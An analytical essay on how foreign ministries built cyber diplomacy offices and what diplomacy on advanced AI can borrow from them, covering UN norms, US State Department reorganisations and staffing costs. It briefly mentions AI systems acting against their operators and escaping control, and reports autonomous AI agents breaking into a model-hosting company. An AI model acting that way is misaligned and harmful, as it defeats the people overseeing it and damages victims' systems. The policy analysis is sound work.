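# How foreign ministries built cyber diplomacy, and what diplomacy on advanced AI can learn from it

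## What cyber diplomacy is and how it compares with diplomacy on advanced AI

Cyber diplomacy is the use of diplomacy to manage relations between states over the security and governance of computer networks. It deals with hacking by foreign intelligence services, cross-border crime, the protection of power grids and hospitals, and disputes over who runs the internet's shared infrastructure. For example, an ambassador might ask a foreign government to stop a hacking group on its territory. Barrinha and Renard's *Cyber-diplomacy* (2017) distinguishes this work from digital diplomacy, which is diplomats' use of digital tools such as social media.

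Diplomats came late to cyber issues. Engineers ran the early internet, and governments mostly sent technical officials from justice, telecoms or economy ministries to discuss it with each other. The diplomats whom Barrinha and Renard interviewed said this changed as meetings and disputes accumulated until somebody had to handle them politically. They recalled no single shock that caused the change. *A Handbook for the Practice of Cyber Diplomacy* (2026), edited by Salvi, Tiirmaa-Klaar and Lewis, puts more weight on attacks: the 2007 campaign against Estonia, the sabotage that accompanied Russia's invasion of Georgia in 2008, and Stuxnet, a computer virus that disrupted an Iranian nuclear enrichment plant. The two accounts are compatible, since much of the discussion at the meetings was about the attacks.

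AI safety diplomacy aims to reduce severe risks from advanced AI, such as misuse for attacks, accidents and loss of human control. "Advanced AI" means the most capable general-purpose models of the day and the agents built on them, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. Developers are the companies that train these models. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists misuses including cyberattacks and the creation of biological or chemical weapons. Loss of control means that a system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) identifies the main global gap as the lack of red lines agreed between states for AI that people could not contain. According to the Oxford AI Governance Initiative's *Oxford AI Diplomacy Lab*, the field also lacks the capacity and support that nuclear security, climate and trade diplomacy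 built up over decades.

### What a foreign ministry does

Barrinha and Renard build on the theorist Hedley Bull, who gave diplomacy five functions: communication between states, negotiation of agreements, gathering information about other countries, reducing friction, and symbolising that a society of states exists. Other parts of government do some of this work, but it isn't their main job. Suppose malware shuts down a country's hospitals. The national cyber agency isolates the machines and compares samples with its foreign counterparts. A regulator asks whether the hospitals had met their legal duties, and the defence ministry considers whether its own units should disrupt the attackers. The foreign ministry raises the attack with the government it suspects, tries to work out what that government intended, and persuades allies to respond together.

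Barrinha and Renard exclude contacts between technical agencies from cyber diplomacy when no diplomat takes part. They acknowledge a grey area in which agencies quarrel over who represents the country. AI will have the same grey area. An AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks, can warn its ministers that a foreign model gives novices dangerous help, but it cannot commit the country to anything or offer a concession in another field in return for action.

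In *Foreign Ministries and Cyber Power*, a 2023 commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, Joe Devanny adds two jobs to the list. Foreign ministries report home on how other governments think about using and regulating a technology, and they keep a state's foreign contacts coherent now that defence ministries and others maintain their own. He also notes that much of what cyber diplomats discuss concerns operations run by the armed forces and intelligence agencies, not the foreign ministry. With advanced AI, the activities under discussion are even further removed from the ministry because they take place inside companies, often in another country.

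### Five terms

A norm is a voluntary, non-binding rule about how states should behave. For example, states should not harm computer emergency response teams, the crews who repair networks after an incident. No court enforces norms, but the political scientist Martha Finnemore argues that states feel pressure to conform when a group they identify with shares the norm, which is why many Western governments take UN texts more seriously than those of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization.

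A treaty, by contrast, binds the states that join it under international law. The Budapest Convention on cybercrime is a treaty with 76 parties, according to *Forging Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (Rice and Lindsey Curtet, 2025), a report for the Paris Peace Forum. No equivalent treaty covers states' own hostile cyber operations. Russia pressed again for binding agreements in July 2026, according to NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026).

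A confidence-building measure is a practical step that lowers the risk of misunderstanding between states. For instance, members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe keep a list of contact points for major cyber incidents and regularly check that the contacts respond.

Attribution is a finding, public or private, that a particular state or group carried out an operation. In 2018 the American and British governments publicly blamed the Russian military for NotPetya, malicious software that had caused an estimated $10 billion of damage the year before.

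Under the consensus rule, a text passes only if no state objects, which gives each state an effective veto. In 2010 the South African member of a UN expert group withheld consent until the chair added help for poorer countries to the report. The UN's new permanent forum takes all its decisions by consensus, according to Digital Watch's *3rd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism*. Global Partners Digital (2026), a civil society group, observes that many UN bodies apply consensus flexibly and warns that demanding unanimity would slow the forum and dilute its texts.

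### The record in ten dates

Three kinds of UN body appear in the timeline. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) was a group of 15 to 25 state-nominated experts, and six met on cyber issues. An Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG) was a temporary forum open to all member states. The Global Mechanism is the permanent forum that replaced them. Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, gives 11 July 2025 as the date of the agreement to create it. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the Mechanism's first substantive plenary for 20 to 24 July 2026 and meetings of its thematic groups for 7 to 11 December.

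| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1998 | Russia sponsors the first UN General Assembly resolution on information security. |
| 2004 | The first GGE begins work. |
| 2010 | A GGE agrees a report that puts norms and confidence-building measures on the agenda. |
| 2011 | The United States publishes an international cyber strategy and opens the first foreign ministry office devoted to the subject, which Barrinha and Renard treat as the start of cyber diplomacy proper. |
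| 2013 | A GGE agrees that international law, and the UN Charter in particular, applies in cyberspace. |
| 2015 | A GGE agrees 11 norms. Separately, the United States and China pledge to refrain from economic espionage by hacking. |
| 2019 | The first OEWG opens the talks to every UN member. |
| 2021 | The first OEWG and the sixth GGE both adopt reports. |
| July 2025 | The second OEWG agrees to create a permanent forum. |
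| July 2026 | The Global Mechanism holds its first substantive session. |

### How far the comparison holds

People who write about governing AI have drawn on many precedents. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds proposals modelled on the civil aviation organisation, the UN climate panel, the physics laboratory CERN, financial standard-setters and several arms control agreements. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering and concluded that none is a perfect match. He compared features such as whether the technology has physical parts that governments can control and whether its users are mainly public or private. Cyber diplomacy is also worth comparing feature by feature, because it closely resembles diplomacy on advanced AI in some respects and hardly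 at all in others.

Cyber diplomacy and AI diplomacy differ first in who holds the capability. James Lewis, who served as rapporteur for three of the UN expert groups, estimates in the handbook that perhaps fewer than 30 states can mount real cyberattacks, while espionage and crime go on constantly below that level. Advanced AI comes from a handful of companies. IGCC's *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum* cites a Stanford University count in which industry produced nearly 90 per cent of the notable models of 2024. A government that accepts a cyber norm makes a promise mainly about its own officers, but a promise of restraint in training AI would be about firms, and the government would need laws or contracts to keep it. The cyber record is therefore a poor guide to how governments would carry out a promise about AI development. It may also make the bargaining look harder than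 it is, since only a few governments have a leading AI developer in their country.

Once a model is in use, though, the problems it poses for diplomats look much more like those of cyber diplomacy. The United Nations' *Navigating the Challenges of AI in Cyberspace* transcribes a meeting held alongside the Global Mechanism's July session, where the head of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, described a break-in that month at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Autonomous AI agents had gained a foothold in its systems. The safeguards on the leading closed models prevented the company from using them to analyse the attack, so its staff used a model that anyone can download, apparently of Chinese origin. The case combines many possible attackers, a private victim and tools that cross borders freely, all of which cyber diplomats have dealt with before.

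The comparison is weakest on the second feature, the source of the danger. Cyber diplomacy mostly concerns what other states intend to do. Diplomats treated even NotPetya, which spread far beyond its Ukrainian targets, as an attack with a culprit. Rice and Lindsey Curtet's blueprint for AI likewise covers deliberate harm and sets aside malfunctions and wider systemic effects. But a serious accident with advanced AI might involve no hostile actor, and it could hurt the country where it began as badly as any rival. Attribution would still matter for finding the fault, but the blame and sanctions that usually follow would make little sense.

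This difference could work in the diplomats' favour. A government that keeps a cyber norm gives up something useful, such as access to a rival's power grid, whereas one that keeps a rule against losing control of AI also protects itself. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reports a statement in which leading scientists from East and West used this reasoning to call for governments to treat AI safety as a global public good. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) contends that the major powers are beginning to agree about catastrophic risks. ICT4Peace's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence Between the United States, China* (2026) summarises a study with a similar finding, which also covers the European Union, India and Brazil. These are signs of similar worries, which fall well short of a commitment. A worried government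 may still hurry its developers along if it expects its rival to do so. If the danger is shared, Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* probably proposes the right starting point, a regular exchange of research on risk that doesn't depend on a bargain.

Lewis argues that powerful states give less weight to predicted harms than to harms they have already suffered, and he cites the Geneva Conventions as rules that grew from experience. This is discouraging for those who want rules against loss of control of AI, because they are asking states to act before it happens, whereas cyber diplomats had real intrusions to discuss.

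The third feature is that outsiders see little of either activity, which makes the cyber record more useful than the nuclear one. According to Heli Tiirmaa-Klaar, another of the handbook's editors, classical arms control is almost impossible in cyberspace because the same technology serves civilian and military purposes, and nobody can define a cyber weapon precisely, let alone count such weapons. States therefore made rules about behaviour rather than tools. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* notes that writers on AI also turn to norms, transparency and confidence-building measures where formal verification looks intractable. Evidence on misuse is scattered too, and the Paris Peace Forum holds that no government, company or research institution has more than a fragment of it.

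Advanced AI development is harder to verify than cyber operations in one respect and easier in another. The victim of a cyber operation has logs to examine and a reason to examine them, even if that takes months. A reckless training run has no victim until something goes wrong, so nobody outside the company may ever hear of it. However, training at the largest scale requires data centres and specialised chips, physical assets of the kind that Vermeer counts as a possible means of control. Cyber diplomats never had anything comparable, so someone whose experience comes from cyber talks might give up on verification too early.

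The fourth point of comparison is pace. Rice and Lindsey Curtet prefer cyber to aviation, chemical or nuclear precedents partly because it shares AI's rapid innovation. Lewis denies that cyber technology changes so fast that diplomacy becomes impossible. He has a point about drafting, since a norm against damaging hospitals, for example, describes conduct and applies whatever tool the attacker uses.

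Cyber diplomacy is a fair guide to how to word a rule on AI, but a bad guide to how long negotiators can take to agree on it. Seventeen years passed between Russia's first resolution and the 11 norms, and ten more before states agreed on a permanent forum. Speakers at the July meeting described much faster changes. A Singaporean cyber official said that attackers may now exploit within days or hours weaknesses that once took them weeks. The head of the Cloud Security Alliance recalled that Mythos, an Anthropic model released in April 2026, proved remarkably good at finding software flaws, although Anthropic had trained it for coding and not for security work. Negotiators cannot list in advance capabilities that even the developer did not plan.

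The last point of comparison is secrecy. Lewis recalls that cyber's links to espionage at first made governments reluctant to discuss it at all. Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former White House lawyer, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Year Ahead* that AI for weapons has the same problem, because states closely guard both its development and its use. She expects it to follow the path of cyber operations rather than nuclear weapons. In 2023 she forecast that a binding global agreement would stay out of reach without a major crisis, that states might accept in general terms that existing law applies, and that most real standard-setting would happen at home or among close allies. *National Security AI and the Hurdles to International Regulation* (Deeks 2023) extends the argument to AI in national security decisions more widely. Her later work, which Lawfare discusses, adds that AI systems,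 unlike cyber, can be opaque even to the people who built them, so a government may be unable to explain its own AI even if it wants to.

Deeks is writing about what states do with AI, and cyber looks like the best precedent for that. The models that companies sell are less secret than states' uses of AI, since outsiders can test the released versions, though companies keep unreleased models and training methods private. A government can require developers under its jurisdiction to disclose these, which cyber diplomats could not require of a foreign intelligence service.

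### One diplomacy or two

Devanny (2024) is the clearest advocate of running cyber and AI diplomacy together. *Artificial Intelligence and Cyber Power* points to three overlaps: attackers can compromise AI systems, defenders can use AI to protect networks, and AI opens new methods of attack. A ministry that handles these separately risks taking inconsistent positions on the same incident. Rice and Lindsey Curtet reach a similar conclusion. They advise governments to check first whether existing cyber frameworks can cover an AI risk, and to build something new only where they cannot.

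Some of this is already happening. France has a single ambassador for digital affairs and AI, who spoke at the July meeting. The Paris Peace Forum (2026) launched a network that month to bring AI and cyber specialists together. The forum's organiser also favoured using the UN's cyber talks because most states had felt left out of recent debates on AI and cyber, which the most advanced powers dominated, whereas every state has a seat in the Global Mechanism. Many of these advocates come from the cyber field, so they know it well but also have some stake in its being the model. Cybersecurity firms helped to write Rice and Lindsey Curtet's report, and the 50 people who answered its survey came mainly from Europe and North America.

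The objection is that cyber diplomacy governs how states use a tool, whereas much of the danger from advanced AI arises in building one. Rice and Lindsey Curtet come close to granting this when they write that dialogue is easier on the use and security of technology than on controlling innovation, and that AI is unlikely to upset international law so long as the discussion stays with use. *International Agreements on AI Safety*, which reviews treaty proposals for advanced AI, focuses on development instead. It reports the complaint that AI development escapes the oversight that other high-risk sectors face. On this view, the right precedents are bodies that inspect and license, and a ministry that begins from cyber norms has conceded the main issue, oversight of development, before talks start.

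The distinction between using and building technology is less clear than the objection implies. Some of the 11 norms deal with how technology is made and maintained, including the integrity of supply chains and the responsible reporting of software flaws, but none of them limits what anyone may build. *Withering cyber diplomacy?*, a 2026 conference paper, asks whether broad technology departments are starting to replace cyber units. In a merger, ministries could also lose cyber expertise that they spent a decade acquiring.

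Much of this disagreement comes from people thinking of different risks. The case for joint work on cyber and AI is strong when a state or criminal group uses a model to attack somebody, because cyber diplomats already know most of the adversaries and victims. The case is weaker for accidents inside a developer, where diplomats would mainly have to persuade a foreign government to supervise a company on its territory before anything has gone wrong. The nearest cyber norm holds that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful acts, and a careless training run is not obviously such an act. A ministry can house both kinds of work in one office, but if it writes the AI mandate by adding a paragraph to the cyber one, it is most likely to leave out the supervision of developers.

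## Deciding where the office sits and how senior its head is

When Germany drafted its cybersecurity strategy in 2010 and 2011, its foreign ministry found that 12 departments already dealt with some part of the subject. Barrinha and Renard say ministries set up cyber offices mainly because work was scattered like this across many desks and nobody directed it. A Belgian diplomat gave another reason, that embassies' reports on cyber matters reached the ministry in fragments and a single office could put them together. A ministry that starts on AI today will probably find its work similarly scattered, since AI already comes up in trade, defence, human rights and aid.

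### The main options

A ministry can place a coordinator with a small staff close to the minister. The coordinator can call on any department, and other officials respond because the coordinator has direct access to the minister. The Tony Blair Institute's *A Leaders' Guide to Building a Tech-Forward Foreign Policy* (2022), which surveyed how foreign ministries organise this work, found seven permanent staff in Germany's coordination team. Germany had so many departments working on the subject that it preferred to coordinate them rather than duplicate their work. Such a team costs little and is quick to set up, but it depends on the minister's interest, and an indifferent successor can easily close it.

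A full department or bureau, the option Britain chose, has its own staff and budget. It keeps its knowledge when its head leaves, and it is harder to abolish. But it costs more and takes longer to build, and colleagues elsewhere in the ministry may start to treat the subject as somebody else's job.

The ministry can also put a unit inside an existing wing. In the security wing, the unit works beside arms control negotiators and people who read intelligence every day. In the economic wing, it works beside people who deal with companies, telecoms and technical standards. Either way, the unit tends to inherit the wing's contacts and priorities, which is a problem because the subject involves both security and economics.

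A roving ambassador, or ambassador-at-large, represents the country on a subject instead of in a foreign capital. The title helps the ambassador get meetings with foreign ministers and company heads, and the Tony Blair Institute thinks smaller countries gain most from this. But if the ambassador borrows staff from other departments, much of what they have learned may be lost when the ambassador leaves. The institute counted 19 countries with a dedicated technology, digital or cyber ambassador in March 2022 and 17 with a dedicated office.

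Ministries often combine these options. Germany's coordinator later headed a separate department but kept authority over everyone else in the ministry who handled cyber issues. One of the ministry's diplomats called this "a bit of an odd set-up".

Barrinha's *Cyber-diplomacy: The Emergence of a Transient Field* (2024) draws on 40 interviews with diplomats and experts to explain how the field formed. It describes a process of "diplomatisation", in which the growth of international forums and changes inside each government together turned a technical subject into a diplomatic one. In a blog post about the research, Barrinha writes that ministries tended to copy what they had done at home for similar subjects, and paid less attention to other states or to what was distinctive about cyber. The push came from particular political figures in the United States, Australia and Britain, and from large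 cyberattacks in the Netherlands.

If ministries mostly followed habit, a design's popularity is weak evidence that it works. The United States is more informative because one department tried almost every design within 15 years, and auditors examined some of its choices.

### The American office, 2011 to 2026

The State Department opened its Office of the Coordinator for Cyber Issues in 2011 and placed it in the secretary of state's own office. The coordinator, Christopher Painter, led the department's cyber diplomacy and dealt with the White House and other agencies. He also coordinated the work of the department's regional bureaus, which manage relations with each part of the world. By 2017 the office had 23 staff.

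In July 2017 Insurance Journal (2017) reported that Secretary of State Rex Tillerson would fold the office into the Bureau of Economic and Business Affairs. The coordinator would lose the direct line to the secretary and report through that bureau instead. Painter left at the end of the month. Tillerson told Congress in August that the coordinator was one of 35 special envoys he meant to downgrade, according to Hinck (2017), in *Is the State Department Reorganization Undermining Cyber Diplomacy?*

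A department official defended the merger in a letter quoted in The Hill's *State Dept insists cyber a priority despite office closure*. The official wrote that cybersecurity and the digital economy were converging, and that a stand-alone coordinator could not treat the subject systematically enough. The economic bureau already handled international communications policy, so the merger would bring related work together. Hinck cites a warning from Cameron Kerry, a former Commerce Department official, that the cyber staff would end up talking only to foreign officials who worked on economics. Fidler made a less common argument in *U.S. Cyber Diplomacy Requires More than an Office*. He thought a separate office made sense only if the White House treated cyber diplomacy as a priority, and he saw no sign that it did.

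It is hard to tell how much harm the demotion did. Hinck points to a UN expert group's failure to agree in the summer of 2017, but the talks collapsed in June, while Painter was still in post. A missed deadline is better evidence. A presidential order had required the department to deliver a strategy for international engagement on cybersecurity by 24 September 2017, and in early October nobody seemed able to tell Hinck whether it had done so. *Cyber Diplomacy* (2025), testimony from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, dates the published version to 31 May 2018.

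The office kept operating after the announcement of its closure. GAO attributes the 2018 document to it, and the Tony Blair Institute found a deputy coordinator still doing the coordinator's job in March 2022. But the office no longer had a senior head who reported to the secretary.

Congress and the department then produced rival plans for a replacement. In January 2019 members of Congress introduced the Cyber Diplomacy Act, which would have gathered international cybersecurity, the digital economy and internet freedom into one office. That June the department notified Congress of a narrower bureau for cyberspace security and the security side of emerging technologies. The two disagreed about whether the person who confronts a foreign government over hacking should also negotiate with it over telecoms and online freedom. AI would raise the same question, because a government may want to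 sell models to a country while also warning it about them.

GAO criticised the department's plan twice. In September 2020 it found that the department had neither informed nor involved the other agencies that work on international cyber issues, which raised the risk of duplicated effort. GAO (2021) then found that the department could not show data or evidence to support its design. By then, HSToday reported, the secretary of state had approved the new bureau.

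The department started again under the Biden administration. In May and June 2021 its officials consulted the defence, commerce and homeland security departments, the National Security Council and the national cyber director's office. They also assessed which staff and skills the department lacked, and spent months reviewing proposals with people inside and outside it. GAO accepted that this met both criticisms. Any ministry planning an AI office could usefully copy the two checks, which take little effort. But they only test preparation, and could not show whether a broad bureau would work better than a narrow one.

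The Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy, which opened in April 2022, was closer to the broad model in the congressional bill. Its first permanent head, Nathaniel Fick, was an ambassador-at-large who needed the Senate's approval and reported to the deputy secretary, the department's second-ranking official. The bureau had policy units for cyberspace security, telecoms and internet policy, and digital freedom, plus a unit for planning and foreign aid. Officials told GAO that bureau status had reduced bureaucratic obstacles and won them support from senior colleagues. They had an obvious interest in saying so, and GAO judged in 2025 that it was too early to measure progress on the bureau's strategy.

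The new bureau also had to share its subject with a bureau that led on cybercrime and another that led on human rights online. Officials told GAO that the department had divided the roles deliberately, but admitted that explaining who did what remained a constant job.

AI made these decisions harder. In January 2023, nine months after the bureau opened, the department created a special envoy for critical and emerging technology, whose brief included AI, quantum computing and biotechnology. The envoy reported directly to the secretary, one level higher than the cyber ambassador did. Bureau officials told GAO that the two offices overlapped on issues involving both AI policy and internet governance. A foreign diplomat with a question about AI could reasonably have contacted either office.

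Fick left in January 2025. On 22 April the new secretary of state, Marco Rubio, announced a reorganisation that made the bureau report to the under secretary for economic growth, a level below the deputy secretary. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the plan also created a Bureau of Emerging Threats in the arms control wing to work on cybersecurity and the proliferation of AI. Defense One's *Read the State Department's new org chart* reports that the department planned to close 132 offices in total and cut some 15 per cent of its domestic workforce.

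The layoffs came on 11 July. Nextgov/FCW's *State Department cuts hit cyber diplomats doing international engagements* (2025) reported that the department cut around 1,350 posts. The cyber bureau lost between nine and eleven people, according to Cybersecurity Dive's report that month. That was about a tenth of the 108 posts in its budget, but it included five of the eight people who handled relations with particular countries and regions. The department also moved to dismiss Liesyl Franz, its senior official for cyberspace security, and reassigned the bureau's acting head.

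The department then split up the bureau, moving the cyberspace security team to the Bureau of Emerging Threats and many of the digital freedom staff to the public diplomacy wing. The bureau kept telecoms and internet policy and the team that ran foreign cyber aid. The department dismissed all five civil servants in the technology envoy's office and, according to a notice to lawmakers that FedScoop described, planned to give that office's work to what remained of the cyber bureau.

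Painter predicted turf wars and said that foreign governments and companies had liked having a "one-stop shop". The department answered that many of the offices it was closing duplicated work done elsewhere or had outlived their purpose. Most of the critics had worked in or close to the old arrangement, and nobody had yet measured the effects they predicted. Their most specific concern was that the people who respond to major hacks now had a different chain of command from the people who fund help for the victims.

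On 7 August 2026 the Senate voted 51 to 47 to confirm a package of about 70 nominees, including Adam Cassady as the second ambassador-at-large. The post had been vacant for about a year and a half. Nextgov/FCW's *Senate confirms Adam Cassady to run State Department cyberspace bureau* (2026) describes his remit as not entirely clear. Matishak, in *US cyber ambassador nominee Cassady confirmed in Senate*, is also unsure how much influence he will have.

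*Nominations* (2026), the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's record of Cassady's April hearing, shows that the bureau now leads on critical and emerging technologies and that the committee's chairman expected Cassady to help advance the administration's AI Action Plan. Cassady wrote that adding science and technology had reduced overlap. But a 2022 law makes the ambassador the department's principal official on cyberspace, and much of the cyber staff now works in another bureau. Asked about this, Cassady promised to follow the law. Congress had written the bureau's duties into law to protect it. The bureau and the ambassador's title have survived, but the law did not keep the staff together or preserve the reporting line to the deputy secretary.

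For AI, the result is that promoting the technology is separated from dealing with its dangers. When a senator asked about the European Union's AI Act, Cassady said he would press the EU to refrain from excessive regulation, which is a normal task for an official in an economic wing. A foreign government that feared an American model might escape its developer's control would want to talk to somebody else, and it's not obvious from the outside who that would be.

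### Offices in other countries

Few other countries have reorganised as often. The table compares five of them. The details for Australia, France and India come mainly from the Tony Blair Institute's 2022 survey, so staff numbers may have changed since.

| Country | Head and date | Place in government | Remit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | Ambassador-at-large, first appointed in 2018 | Foreign ministry | Cyber diplomacy |
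| Australia | Ambassador; first cyber ambassador named in 2016 | Branch of the foreign affairs and trade department; the ambassador chairs a quarterly cross-government group | Cyber at first, critical technology added later |
| United Kingdom | Policy department, more than ten years old by 2023 | Foreign Office, alongside a separate department for international technology policy | UN and regional talks, help for other states' cyber defences |
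| France | Ambassador for digital affairs since 2017, now also for AI | Foreign ministry, with about 30 staff from across it and three special advisers | Digital affairs and AI |
| India | A division with no ambassador of its own in 2022 | External affairs ministry | Monitoring new technologies, advice to ministers, coordination |

Australia's quarterly group is the most useful detail in the table. The ambassador chairs it, and its members come from the departments that help carry out the country's cyber and technology foreign policy. Chairing the group gives the ambassador influence at home that a title alone does not. An ambassador without that role would learn of colleagues' decisions only after they were made.

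France solves a similar problem by taking advisers from outside the foreign ministry. Of the ambassador's three special advisers, one comes from the national cybersecurity agency and one from the economy ministry. The ambassador can therefore find out quickly what the technical and economic sides of government think, without having authority over either.

In Britain, technology expertise and diplomacy have sat in different ministries. The Tony Blair Institute warned in 2022 that the ministry then in charge of technology might lack diplomatic experience, while the Foreign Office might lack the knowledge to drive policy abroad. The gap is wider for AI, because the people who test models usually work outside the foreign ministry and its embassies.

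India's division was mostly advisory in 2022. It supported senior officials, coordinated India's representation in international forums and worked with other ministries. This modest design suits a country that wants to follow a technology before committing to positions on it, but works less well for one that needs someone who can telephone a foreign minister at short notice.

It is also hard to tell from a job title what a diplomat does. China's science and technology ministry had about 140 technology diplomats in more than 50 countries, according to the Tony Blair Institute, but their job was to spot breakthroughs and investment opportunities. Barrinha found that some cyber diplomats only followed UN discussions, while others also covered disinformation, 5G networks or AI. Denmark's technology ambassador deals mainly with companies. A ministry should find out what the holder of another country's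 post does week to week before copying it.

### What a small AI unit would cost

GAO reports that the American cyber bureau had a budget of about $24 million in each of fiscal years 2023 and 2024 for 108 posts, or roughly $222,000 a post. At that average, a 12-person AI unit would cost about $2.7 million a year.

Other figures give similar results. The Center for Presidential Transition's *Ambassador at Large for Cyberspace and Digital Policy* lists $20.65 million and 99 posts for fiscal 2023, or about $209,000 per post, which would bring the unit's cost down to $2.5 million. CyberScoop's *Tillerson to officially eliminate cyber coordinator office* reported that the 2017 merger would move $5.5 million to the economic bureau. If all of that was for the coordinator's 23 staff, it came to about $239,000 each, before adjusting for inflation. A first budget could reasonably start from this range.

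It would still be only a start, because an average from a large bureau hides several costs:

- **Aid to other countries.** The United States announced $37 million of non-military cyber assistance for Ukraine in 2023 alone, more than the whole bureau's operating budget.
- **People on other budgets.** The bureau had trained more than 250 cyber and digital officers by March 2025, far more than it had posts, and it borrowed expertise from other agencies. An AI unit would lean on an AI safety institute for testing in the same way.
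- **Fixed costs.** A unit of 12 needs a head, secure communications and legal advice, much as a unit of 100 does, so each post carries a larger share.
- **Salaries.** AI specialists can earn far more in industry, and a ministry may have to pay above its usual scale or borrow people from elsewhere.
- **Empty posts.** Dividing by posts understates the cost per person at work if some of them are vacant.

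The figure also reflects American wages, so a ministry elsewhere should use the same method with its own numbers. A team of 12 would be an ordinary size for this kind of work. It would be larger than Germany's coordination team was in 2022 and less than half the size of the staff around the French ambassador.

### AI envoys, and whether to merge the offices

By late 2026 France was the clearest example of a foreign ministry with AI in an ambassador's title. The American technology envoy covered AI from 2023 until the 2025 cuts, and Cassady's bureau has since taken on that work. The title of Australia's ambassador for cyber affairs and critical technology is broad enough to include AI. Some leaders have appointed their own envoys. Anne Bouverot prepared the Paris AI summit of February 2025 as President Macron's special envoy, and Kenya's president named Philip Thigo special envoy on technology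 in 2023.

An envoy of the president or prime minister can get quick decisions and speak for the whole government, which is valuable at a summit. But embassies report to the foreign ministry, and so do the diplomats who must follow up with 50 governments afterwards. If the envoy has no team in the ministry, nobody will pursue the promises made at the summit.

Cyber and AI plainly overlap as subjects, but that doesn't settle whether a ministry should merge their offices. In his RUSI commentary, Devanny asked whether Britain's Foreign Office would be more coherent if it joined its cyber department to the one for international technology policy. He added that a larger policy team needs a matching increase in research staff, or the ministry gets less from both. The Tony Blair Institute thought the overlap called for strong coordination but did not require a merger. Barrinha expects that cyber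 diplomacy may eventually become a branch of technology diplomacy. In 2020, however, the European Union set up a digital diplomacy office separate from its existing cyber office.

The American record doesn't settle the question, because no arrangement lasted long enough for anyone to measure its results. It does suggest that how a ministry divides subjects between offices matters more than how many offices it has. In 2023 the State Department separated AI from cyber, and two offices had to agree on who spoke about AI and the internet. In 2025 it separated security from economics, which is worse for AI safety. A dangerous model is also a commercial product, so talks with the government of the country where its developer is based will quickly involve both security and commercial interests.

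A ministry with around a dozen people for AI would therefore be wise to put one ambassador in charge of both cyber and AI, with a team for each. The cyber team would keep its contacts among intelligence agencies and incident responders. The AI team would need its own written mandate and an adviser on loan from the AI safety institute, much as France's ambassador has an adviser from the cybersecurity agency.

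The main objection to sharing an ambassador between cyber and AI is that cyberattacks happen constantly, while the worst AI accidents have not happened yet. The ambassador will be under pressure to put the latest intrusion ahead of a loss of control over AI that may never happen, and over time the AI team could become spare staff for the cyber team. Separate offices would avoid this, but they would need two heads with access to the minister, which few ministries will grant. Reserving staff and a fixed share of the ambassador's time for AI would protect the work less fully, but would be easier to obtain.

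The case for a senior head with quick access to the minister is stronger for AI than it was for cyber. A warning that a foreign developer is about to release a dangerous model may leave only days for a decision. If the warning has to pass through an economic wing, it will reach officials whose job is to promote the AI industry, and even conscientious ones may ask for another week of evidence. The AI safety head should have the right to contact the minister directly in an emergency, even if everyday work goes through a bureau.

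### Signs that an office is failing

The first signs of unclear roles are small, such as two offices sending different people to the same meeting or an embassy not knowing where to forward a question. A ministry can check by asking several departments who would answer if a foreign government called tonight about an accident with an AI model. If they give different names, the ministry has a problem that reorganising may not fix, since GAO found officials still explaining their roles after the 2022 reform. A more serious sign is that another ministry conducts the main talks, as the US Treasury does in AI talks with China.

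Vacancies are easier to see, and they can last. Fick held the office for less than three of the nine years between Painter's departure and Cassady's confirmation. Deputies and acting heads did the work the rest of the time. They may do it well, but foreign counterparts know that someone else could soon replace them or reverse what they agree to. Vacancies lower down can do as much damage with less publicity, including those that the July 2025 layoffs created among staff who dealt with foreign governments.

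Loss of access to the minister is the most serious warning sign, and it can happen even when the head of the office keeps the same rank. Cassady has the same rank as Fick had, but his bureau sits a level lower in the department. The number of officials between the head of the office and the minister is a rough measure of access. A better measure is how often the two meet and whether the minister has changed a decision as a result. An office that has not changed a decision in a year has probably lost its influence, even if it still produces papers and attends conferences.

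## Hiring, training and keeping people who understand the technology

Cyber diplomats are still scarce. Heli Tiirmaa-Klaar, Estonia's ambassador for cyber diplomacy from 2018 to 2021, writes in the handbook edited by Salvi and colleagues that the world's cyber diplomatic teams would fit into one large conference room at the United Nations. Military cyber commands employ far more people. She thinks a ministry needs at least five to seven diplomats to cover the subject. At the American cyber bureau's average cost per post, that would be between $1.1 million and $1.6 million a year. The subject ranges from international law and human rights to how an intrusion works, and Tiirmaa-Klaar acknowledges that few people combine a good grasp of the technology with solid negotiating experience.

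### What happened when diplomats met engineers

The most direct evidence on how the two kinds of expertise came together is *Diplomacy in the age of expertise* (2026), which Johann Ole Willers of Copenhagen Business School and Lars Gjesvik of the Norwegian Institute of International Affairs (NUPI) published in *International Affairs*. They followed the UN's Groups of Governmental Experts. According to NUPI's *How do diplomats work with technology?*, they interviewed former diplomats, collected interviews that others had recorded for podcasts, seminars and newspapers, and read the documents they could find on the negotiations. They also mapped the delegates' careers and home countries, so they could follow both what states were negotiating about and who took part.

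Digital technology didn't fit any existing branch of diplomacy, so governments looked for a subject that resembled it. Russia proposed starting the talks in the UN's disarmament forums, and its proposal was adopted. Gjesvik calls this a strange choice in many ways and says it still restricts how diplomats work on technology. The choice also brought disarmament diplomats together with technical experts who didn't share their vocabulary, and the talks stalled.

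Willers and Gjesvik date the breakthrough to when the United States put more resources into the issue. Its negotiators found a way to adapt ideas from Cold War disarmament to how networks work. Michele Markoff, a long-serving American negotiator, gives an example in the handbook. States could not count malicious software as they count missiles, but they could agree that the existing laws of war cover the harm it does. To see this, a negotiator had to know something about both software and arms control. People who knew both translated between the two professions, which kept diplomats useful in a field that engineers might have taken over.

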